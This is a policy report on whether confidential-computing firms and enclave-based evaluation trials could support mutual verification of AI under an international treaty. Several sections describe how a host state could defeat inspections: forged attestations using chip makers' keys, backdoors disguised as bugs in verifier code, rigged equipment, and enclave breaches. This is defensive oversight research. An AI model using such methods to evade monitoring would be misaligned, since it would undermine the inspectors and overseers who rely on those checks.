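Three of the four firms are Californian. Fortanix has its office in Santa Clara (Fortanix, *A Single Control Plane for Your Confidential Computing Stack*), and Anjuna launched Seaglass from Palo Alto (Anjuna, 2023).

| Firm | Base | Government links |
|---|---|---|
| Fortanix | Santa Clara | Counted several US agencies among its customers in 2022 |
| Anjuna | Palo Alto | Took part in a US Navy test |
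| Opaque | San Francisco | Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council invested |
| Edgeless Systems | Bochum, Germany | North Rhine-Westphalia's civil servants use Privatemode |

A government can influence a supplier simply by being a major customer. A firm that earned much of its revenue from US agencies would find it hard to refuse them a favor, and a small German firm might have the same difficulty with its public-sector clients.

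Opaque's investors had more varied interests. The venture firm Walden Catalyst led the funding round that Opaque announced in February, and Intel's venture arm, Intel Capital, invested again. The Advanced Technology Research Council, the government body behind Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, joined as an investor and strategic partner. A minority stake doesn't let an investor alter the code, and Intel's stake matters less than the keys Intel already controls. But the Abu Dhabi institute also sold Opaque cryptographic technology, so a suspicious inspector would want to review that technology separately and check what information the investors could demand. Anthropic's takeover of the team is a bigger problem, because Anthropic is one of the developers that inspectors would probably examine under a treaty.

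Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a court that meets in private can also order a company to help with surveillance and tell nobody. It is less clear whether a court could make a company sign false software. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write and sign a special version of the iPhone's software, so that agents could guess the passcode on a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on the question. This uncertainty would hardly reassure a Chinese inspector, since the government could also ask a firm to cooperate without a court order.

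Export law creates the opposite risk, because it can force a firm to stop helping. The US Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends software, updates or technical advice to particular foreign organizations, and in 2019 it put the Chinese chip makers Huawei and Hygon on its restricted list. An inspectorate that relied on Fortanix could stop receiving security updates in the middle of a dispute, when it would need them most. A treaty could exempt verification software, but only for as long as the US government honored the exemption.

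### Is a German firm with open code better placed?

Edgeless Systems is subject mainly to German and EU law. German surveillance law requires telecommunications providers to assist the intelligence services in secret, but it may not apply to a company that writes attestation software. The EU controls exports of some encryption products but exempts software in the public domain, and US rules also exempt most published source code. Once Contrast's code is public, neither the EU nor the US can easily withdraw it, and reproducible builds let each side compile its own copy.

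A Chinese inspector might still see Germany mainly as an American ally. Even a neutral country's reputation has misled governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries. The agencies had the machines weakened so they could read customers' messages. Some of those customers had presumably chosen a Swiss supplier because Switzerland was neutral.

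Edgeless Systems is better placed than Fortanix or Anjuna to be trusted by rival states, mostly because its code is open rather than because it is German. Anjuna could remove much of that advantage by publishing Seaglass in a form that others could rebuild, and a German firm with closed code would have only a slight advantage. Skeptical reviewers would still need to examine the open code, because an intelligence service that wanted a backdoor in Edgeless's Contrast would probably disguise it as an ordinary bug. Contrast has had enough ordinary bugs that one more might attract little suspicion.

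### Who controls the chip makers' keys

Even if China reviewed every line of Contrast, compiled it in Beijing and ran its own verifier, the verifier would still have to check whether AMD, Intel or NVIDIA had certified the key that signed each report. That check can't establish whether the chip maker issued the certificate honestly, even when the software is neutral.

A chip maker can hold both the secrets and the certificates used for attestation, as AMD does for cloud companies. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes how a cloud company asks AMD's Key Distribution System for certificates and for "hash sticks", the chained secrets from which processors derive one type of attestation key. Anyone who controlled that system could therefore forge attestation reports.

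Installing the firms' software on site doesn't remove this dependence, since Fortanix includes external attestation services even in the design of its on-premises product.

The dependence affects the two sides differently. When American inspectors check a Chinese data center full of American chips, the chip makers have little motive to help the host cheat, so the inspectors mainly have to worry about attacks by the host. When Chinese inspectors check an American data center, the host and the chip makers answer to the same government. If that government could obtain false certificates at will, China could learn nothing from a valid report. American inspectors would face the same problem in a data center built on Chinese chips. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on chip makers from one country.

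### What Chinese processors offer

Hygon makes the closest Chinese equivalent to AMD's SEV-SNP, called China Secure Virtualization (CSV). Jiang, in *HYGON Secure Virtualization*, describes three generations:

- CSV encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key.
- CSV2 also encrypts the virtual machine's registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on.
- CSV3 adds hardware that blocks the host from reading or writing the virtual machine's private memory. The host still allocates the memory, but then hands it to a separate secure processor, which manages it.

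The operator has to reserve memory for CSV3, up to 80% of the machine's total. None is reserved by default, so inspectors would need to confirm that the operator had reserved some and that the workload was using it.

Hygon's chips can also attest. Alibaba Cloud describes a system in which the chip signs a report containing the public key for a TLS connection, and the software puts that report in the connection's certificate. Sardar and colleagues have since shown that tying a report to a public key doesn't secure the connection, so this system would probably need the same kind of fix as Contrast.

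Huawei's cloud offers enclaves called QingTian. Their attestations lead back to a root certificate in Huawei's name, valid for up to 30 years, according to Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification*. If Huawei's cloud were under inspection, Huawei would in effect be vouching for itself.

*Ascend-CC* (2024) describes a research prototype, built on Huawei's Ascend 910A AI chip, that protects a model and its data even from the server's CPU. NVIDIA's usual arrangement needs a trusted CPU as well as a trusted GPU, so a finished version of the Huawei design would leave inspectors with one less processor to check. The prototype runs on one older chip and would need much more development to become a product that could cover a data center.

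Using Chinese chips would move the root of trust to China without making it neutral. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support intelligence work and keep it secret. Since 2021, companies have also had to report newly found flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. An American inspector would have to assume that the Chinese government might learn of a weakness in Hygon's chips well before foreign inspectors did.

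None of the four firms appears to support a Chinese processor. Fortanix lists Intel and AMD hardware and the protected services of Amazon and Microsoft. Anjuna publishes release notes for AMD, Intel and Amazon, and its 2023 claim that Seaglass ran on "any server chipset" referred to Intel and AMD. Edgeless Systems' *Prepare a bare-metal instance* lists two generations of AMD processors and two of Intel's for Contrast. One of the AMD generations is Milan, from which researchers have extracted the secret seed. Opaque's Weight Custody Manifest also requires an AMD or Intel machine.

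Adding Hygon should be technically feasible, because Trustee, an open-source program for checking attestations, already accepts Hygon's CSV reports (Red Hat, *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee*). But customers in America and Europe have little reason to ask for it, and US trade restrictions would discourage a Californian firm from working closely with Hygon.

### How nuclear inspectors learn to trust equipment

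Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with radiation detectors. A host won't allow a foreign detector near a warhead without first examining the detector, because it might record secrets. But once the host has had the detector alone, the inspectors can't be sure its readings are still accurate. Arms-control specialists call the inspectors' side of this problem authentication.

The two sides can reduce their suspicions by designing the equipment together, as American and Soviet technical teams did during the Cold War. Harack and colleagues attribute the success of the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, partly to equipment for checking missiles as they left a Soviet plant. Work on that equipment had started years before the treaty. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency experts worked on detectors that would measure plutonium in a closed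 container but reveal only whether it passed.

Random selection helps when the host supplies the equipment. Suppose it delivers ten identical detectors, and the inspectors pick one to use and three to take apart. If the host has rigged r of the ten, its chance of having a rigged detector in use without the inspectors finding another is

(r/10) × C(10 − r, 3) / C(9, 3),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The host does best by rigging two, which gives it a 13% chance of success. If it rigs more, the inspectors are more likely to find one, and if it rigs only one, they probably won't use it.

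Taking equipment apart is useful only if the inspectors can understand what they find. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a detector for warhead inspections built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, which an expert can trace under a microscope. Its design is also too old for anyone to have planted a backdoor in it with such inspections in mind.

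These practices work even better for software. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could write a verifier together, publish it and pay outsiders to find flaws. The states wouldn't need random selection, because a hash can show that every copy matches the version they reviewed, whereas nuclear inspectors have no equivalent test for a crate of detectors.

Advanced chips are much harder to check than either. Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect tens of billions of transistors, in dozens of layers, without destroying the chip. No one can prove that two finished chips are identical, so inspectors who take one apart learn little for certain about the next. Joint design would require companies such as NVIDIA and its manufacturer, TSMC, to reveal trade secrets that their governments also want to protect.

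Baker and colleagues suggest stripping a random sample of chips layer by layer and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. If a host had altered 1% of 100,000 GPUs, inspectors who destroyed 300 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, assuming they recognized the alteration. If the host needed only one altered chip, the chance would fall to 0.3%. At $30,000 each, the 300 GPUs would cost $9 million before any scanning.

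Sampling could also reveal a backdoor that the chip maker had put in every chip, but only if the company disclosed the design for comparison and the inspectors understood it. Sampling could not reveal whether the maker had secretly kept a copy of a chip's key, because the chip would look the same either way.

### Several verifiers, paired chips and open silicon

Harack and colleagues suggest that three systems could record a data center's network traffic, one from each side and one from a third party, and raise an alarm if their records differ. A treaty could do the same with attestation. American inspectors might use Fortanix's software, Chinese inspectors their own program, and a neutral body might use Contrast. If one program contained a bug or a backdoor, its results would probably differ from the others'. This would greatly reduce the need to trust any one firm or its code. But all three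 programs would check each report against the same chip maker's certificates, so they would all accept a report forged with the chip maker's keys.

To avoid relying on a single company's keys, a treaty could require two attestations, one backed by an American company and one by a Chinese company. A processor can attest only to itself, so the host would have to run the same job on both kinds of machine or add a second signing device to each server.

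CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a way to add a second device to the server, a cheap, standardized security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A certificate authority of the customer's choice certifies the TPM's key. The TPM and the authority then certify a virtual TPM inside each confidential virtual machine (CVM), and the virtual TPM measures and signs what the machine loads. A verifier can check this chain as well as the processor's own report. The system is in production on Hygon's processors, and as of October 2025 its developers were still working on support for AMD and Intel processors. Under a treaty, the inspectorate could act as the certificate authority.

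The virtual TPM depends on the processor to keep its key secret. If the processor's maker helped the host get inside the CVM, the host could copy the key and produce both signatures. The hypervisor also passes the virtual TPM's certificate request to the physical chip, so a hostile host might substitute a request from a fake virtual TPM. The authority could prevent this by first checking the processor's report, but that would bring back the dependence on the processor's maker.

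Running the job twice avoids a shared processor but creates other problems. Different AI chips round numbers differently, so honest results might not match exactly. Two brands may also have related weaknesses. If a host had a 10% chance of forging each brand's report, and the chances were independent, it could forge both only

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of the time. But Hygon built its first processors on a design licensed from AMD, and an attack that worked on both would leave the chance close to 10%. Either government could also halt the inspections by ordering its chip maker to stop issuing certificates.

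Gloria Z prefers open silicon, chips whose designs anyone can examine. The OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square projects already produce open designs for security components, and some are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Gloria Z expects rivals to end up sharing security-critical hardware, as they already share encryption algorithms and the Linux kernel, because everyone can check it. However, an open chip design doesn't show what the factory made, whereas anyone can test an algorithm on their own computer. Baker and colleagues point out that an open security component could even be a decoy that the rest of the chip ignores.

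Open designs also don't determine who holds a chip's keys. The Trustless TEE Initiative is exploring chips that would generate their own keys from variations in their silicon, so they would not need keys from their maker. Both sides could then watch a chip produce its public key and record it themselves, though they would still need to know that the circuit worked as designed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely about whether states could use verification hardware to check each other. The most optimistic expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

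States could instead run the most sensitive checks in a small data center that they jointly built and guarded, preferably in a neutral country. Inspectors from both sides would know which machines were inside, so they wouldn't need a chip maker to certify the machines remotely. The machines could still contain a hidden backdoor, but cutting the building off from outside networks would make the backdoor harder to use. Harack and colleagues expect that each state might want the right to wipe or destroy the computers if the other tried to seize them. They know of no public, robust solution to the security problems of such a building.

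## Trials of attested AI audits and the competing suppliers

Evaluators have run a few tests of AI models inside enclaves, with each side's material hidden from the other. A treaty inspectorate would want to test a state's declared models in much the same way, though under far less friendly conditions.

### The pilot by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) tried a confidential evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe it was the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for this purpose across two organizations. The test used public material in place of real secrets. Anthropic supplied the model, GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has at most 1.5 billion parameters, and AISI supplied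 the questions, five rows from a public set of biology problems called CAMEL-bio.

Each organization ran its own server. The enclave was on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a machine with AMD SEV-SNP and an H100. All of them ran PySyft, OpenMined's open-source program for computing on data that its owner won't hand over. The evaluation had five steps:

1. Each side published a mock version of its asset, with the right format and invented contents.
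2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mocks, and submitted it with rules on who could use the inputs and see the results.
3. Staff at both organizations read the code and approved it. They could also check the enclave through Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services.
4. The two servers sent the real assets to the enclave over encrypted connections, and the enclave ran the code.
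5. The researcher received the result, and the enclave erased its data and shut down.

Two friendly organizations, with everyone on the same call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to complete the process for a test with five questions. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the results took 71 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, writing, reading and approving. Rival states would check every line for tricks and might take weeks.

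The participants also found there was too much technical detail to deal with, and asked for something like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which Anthropic would be unlikely to allow for one of its own models. On a larger cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal more about a model's design.

### Larger models and real secrets

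Three later trials went further. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe tests that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran on enclaves from their company, Tinfoil. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which AVERI, a nonprofit research institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute evaluated a Google model, and the evaluators and Google each had information to keep from the other.

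| Trial | Model | Hardware | Real secrets | Measured cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2 | AMD SEV-SNP and an H100 | None | Not measured |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | Amazon's Nitro enclaves, without a GPU | None | 2.2 times the price per token |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Eight H200s | None in the model, which is public | 6.7% slower, or 33.4% with tools for looking inside the model |
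| Google, AVERI and Singapore, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Intel TDX and an H100 | Model and questions | Not measured |

The 2025 enclave produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, while an ordinary GPU produced 202. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues list, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. Most of that gap came from running a language model on a CPU. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, and it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. An inspector who tested a compressed copy would be testing a slightly weaker model than the one in service.

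Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation of confidential computing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still called it the central limitation in April 2026. Two months later, the GLM-5.1 test used eight GPUs.

Pour Demain also wanted to examine the model's internals as well as its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need this access to find hidden risks. The software for this copies the numbers that pass between the model's layers, and it works only if the CPU sends jobs to the GPU one at a time instead of in the usual bundles. This raised the slowdown from 6.7% to 33.4%.

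The tool slowed the work more than the enclave did. In a comparison on another model, sending jobs one at a time raised the time for a task from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds without protection, and adding protection raised it to 2.114 seconds. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could send jobs one at a time only for the layers under study. An inspectorate could tolerate the current version, since it would examine a model far less often than customers use it.

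The trial with Google came closest to a real inspection. MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, supplied AVERI with prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Google sent the model's weights to the enclave, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the result for Google DeepMind in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot had not reached this milestone, because it protected nothing confidential.

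Google's serving code was harder to handle than its weights. Google didn't want to reveal all of the code, but AVERI had to be sure it wouldn't leak the audit questions. OpenMined's software lets a party hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an approved list. These functions, such as one that adds two tables of numbers, can't send data out. Google's code also relied on proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly went ahead with some code that nobody outside Google had inspected.

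Google also ran the cloud and the service that signed and checked the attestations. Outsiders can read the source of the operating system in the enclave, but they can't reproduce individual builds, because Google's private signing keys are among the inputs. AVERI therefore had to trust Google not to cheat to know that Google couldn't see the questions. This is still an improvement on typing the questions into Google's ordinary service, because it protects them from accidents and careless staff, but it would not satisfy an inspector who suspected Google.

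An inspectorate should also have someone formally analyze the connection to the enclave before relying on OpenMined's system. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, the signed report contains the enclave's public key and a random number from the user, the same pair that failed to secure Contrast's connections. OpenMined's system may avoid the flaw in some other way.

Work on certifying training is at an earlier stage. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents software that wraps each training step and streams a certificate to the verifier, because the certificates are too large to keep on the training machine. The developer has to add only a few lines to existing code. Trials of protocols for checking declared work inside enclaves have so far used a small model on a CPU, and Gloria Z thinks the protocols still need testing with frontier models.

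None of the four firms appears among the participants in these trials. OpenMined's software handled the approvals in two of them, and Tinfoil supplied the enclaves for another. *Attestable Audits*, by Cambridge researchers, used software they wrote themselves.

### Five jobs an inspectorate might buy

The four firms do have products that cover part of each job.

| Job | Closest product | Missing piece |
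|---|---|---|
| Private test of a declared model | Privatemode or Armet AI | Joint approval of the test code |
| Custody of model weights | Fortanix's Data Security Manager or Opaque's Weight Custody Manifest | Hardware that resists its owner |
| Attested logs of inference | TRACE, which Opaque started | A signed record for every answer |
| Trusted cluster for sensitive data | Contrast or Armet AI | Protection across many machines, in a building that both sides guard |
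| Checking attestations | Contrast, Anjuna's Policy Manager or Fortanix's Confidential Computing Manager | Support for Chinese chips and a registry of inspected machines |

Privatemode already hides a user's prompts from the operator, as private tests require. But its users accept whatever software the service runs, while inspectors and a host would each want a veto over the other's code. PySyft provides this mutual veto and is open source, so Edgeless Systems or Fortanix could add it to their products without inventing much. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of evaluation is young, which no supplier can change. Even a perfectly confidential test may therefore fail to measure what matters for the treaty.

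Custody of weights would benefit the host more than the inspectorate. Irregular, a security company that wrote a white paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, distinguishes the owner of a model from the cloud provider that runs it and from the user. In a treaty inspection, the host is often both owner and provider, so it needs protection only when its weights go to a machine that the inspectors control. Opaque's manifest was meant for a similar case. However, an intelligence service might physically attack a server in its possession, which customers rarely do.

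An attested log of inference would let inspectors confirm which model produced a particular answer. Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol in which the enclave signs a record linking the prompt, the answer, the model's audit score and a hash of the model. A user who received a dangerous answer could then show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed its audit.

Signing every answer separately would be slow, but the chip doesn't have to. Software in the enclave can hash the answers in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, and continue until a single hash is left for the chip to sign. To prove later that one answer was in a batch of n, the host needs to supply only

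log₂ n

hashes, or about 20 for a batch of a million. The host could still leave answers out of the log, which is the same completeness problem that affects every declaration.

The large AI services don't yet give customers anything like this. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern deployed models, found in September that none of the four vendors it examined passes NVIDIA's attestations on to customers through its API. This may change soon, because OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

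The trusted cluster is the furthest from being available for an inspectorate to buy. Baker and colleagues count small clusters that both sides can physically secure as an open problem, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Even in a secured building, a large model may not fit on one machine. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 1.1 trillion parameters at one byte each, minus the space the calculations need. Newer GPUs hold roughly twice as much, but Trask and colleagues expect to need clusters of protected machines, which they describe as their next milestone.

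Software for checking attestations is the easiest component to supply, because it is a fairly small program that runs on the inspectors' own computers and several versions already exist.

### The other suppliers

An inspectorate could use many suppliers besides the four startups. The judgments in this table assume that the host is a state or a large AI company.

| Supplier | Openness | Scale | Independence from the host | Relevant experience |
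|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft clouds | Partial | Very large | Poor, since inspectors might have to check their data centers | Hosted the 2024 pilot and the trial with AVERI |
| Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation services | Limited | Very large | Separate companies, but subject to the US government | NVIDIA's service checked the GPU in the 2024 pilot |
| Confidential Containers | Full | Depends on who runs it | Good | Forms part of commercial products |
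| Apple's and Meta's private AI systems | Partial | Very large | Poor, since both could be hosts | Consumer services |
| Tinfoil | Good | Small | Good | Largest model tested |
| OpenMined | Good | Small | Good | Two trials with governments and AI developers |
| The four startups | Good for Edgeless Systems, limited for most of the rest | Small to medium | Good, except for Opaque since Anthropic took its team | Corporate and government customers |

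The cloud providers have the most machines and staff, and they keep gaining experience. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the two organizations began offering tests of medical AI models in which the hospital's data and the developer's code both stay hidden. Google might be a good supplier for a regulator checking a small developer that rents its computers, but a treaty that relied on Google would, to some extent, be asking it to audit itself.

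Intel's and NVIDIA's services are hard to avoid, but they only check attestation reports. An inspectorate would need other software to control who gets a key, arrange the approvals and keep the inspectors' records.

Confidential Containers is an open-source project for running Kubernetes workloads in CVMs. Its checking program, Trustee, supports Hygon's processors, which gives it an advantage over the four firms' products. Engineers from American and Chinese companies, including Red Hat and Alibaba, have contributed to the project, which may make it easier for rival states to accept. Contrast builds on it. The project doesn't provide round-the-clock support, so an inspectorate would need its own engineers or a support contract with a company such as Red Hat.

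Apple's private AI system is the nearest commercial case of one company checking another's machines. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) announced in June that Apple was extending the system to Google's data centers. According to Google Cloud, the machines combine Intel TDX with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple and Google developed the host software together and made it open source. Inspectors would especially want open-source host software, because the recent software attacks on AMD's processors start in the host software, which the four startups mostly leave to the operator.

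Apple, however, is a customer and can switch suppliers. Neither Apple nor Meta sells its system, but their engineers could be useful advisers, and inspectors could copy the published designs. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced the addition of stored memory to Google's own consumer service in September. An inspector of such a service would have to consider what the memory contains as well as which code is running, since both affect the model's answers.

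Many smaller companies now sell private inference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) names five that have it in production, including Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Venice. Tinfoil directly addresses the unmeasured flag problem. Gloria Z explains that Tinfoil's measured startup command pins a configuration file, and that the first program to run enforces that file and adds the GPUs' evidence to the signed report. Together with the GLM-5.1 test, this makes Tinfoil at least as strong a candidate for private evaluations as any of the four firms. But it is also a startup and could likewise fail or be bought.

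*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches this autumn at competing providers that use enclaves. In one, a server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. In the other, an attacker exploited a flaw in the software inside the enclave, although the enclave itself worked as designed. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these providers share.

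The provider involved in the second breach published its code, and an outside company reviewed each version. The company reported an unprotected entry point about three months before the attack, but missed the flaws that let the attacker through it. Inspectors who chose an open product would still have to pay people to review the code and make sure that somebody acted on what they found.

### What a government team could build itself

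Two governments have started work that could lead to their own verification systems. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* sets out a joint research program between AISI, the technology ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre. In the United States, NIST is working with OpenMined to run evaluations on PySyft, and hopes the work will inform voluntary standards. Governments could also find specialists to hire, since more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on verifying AI in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

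The cost would be modest. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a grant of $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves. At $200,000 per employee per year, that would pay for

10.9 million / (2 × 200,000) ≈ 27 people,

or nearly twice as many as Edgeless Systems employed in 2023. A team of that size could combine Trustee, PySyft and Contrast's public code into a working system for private tests. It couldn't copy Seaglass or Fortanix's key service line by line, but it wouldn't need to, because open programs do similar jobs.

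The strongest argument for using the startups is maintenance. Researchers published six software attacks on AMD's processors in 2026, and each one changed which firmware a verifier should accept. Chip makers also release new processors and GPUs every year or two, and each needs testing with the rest of the system. A startup spreads this work over all its customers, while a government team would do it for one. Startups also learn about faults from customers who use the product every day, whereas an inspectorate's private system might sit idle for months and then fail in front of a hostile host. OpenMined, founded in 2017, took until 2026 to protect real secrets on both sides of an AI evaluation, so a government that started when a treaty was signed would probably start too late.

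However, both sides of a treaty would have to review the software no matter who wrote it. The startups' products include many features that companies want and inspectors don't, such as support for several clouds, and every extra feature adds code in which someone could hide a backdoor. A government team could write a much smaller program. Rival states would also want their own engineers to understand the program well enough to repair it, and engineers usually understand a system better if they built it themselves.

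In the trials, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, which the startups don't sell, now delay a private test more than slow hardware does. An inspectorate could shorten both by negotiating a standard contract and test program in advance and reusing them for each model. It would need lawyers and code reviewers, and could hire a firm such as Edgeless Systems by the month to adapt and maintain the code.
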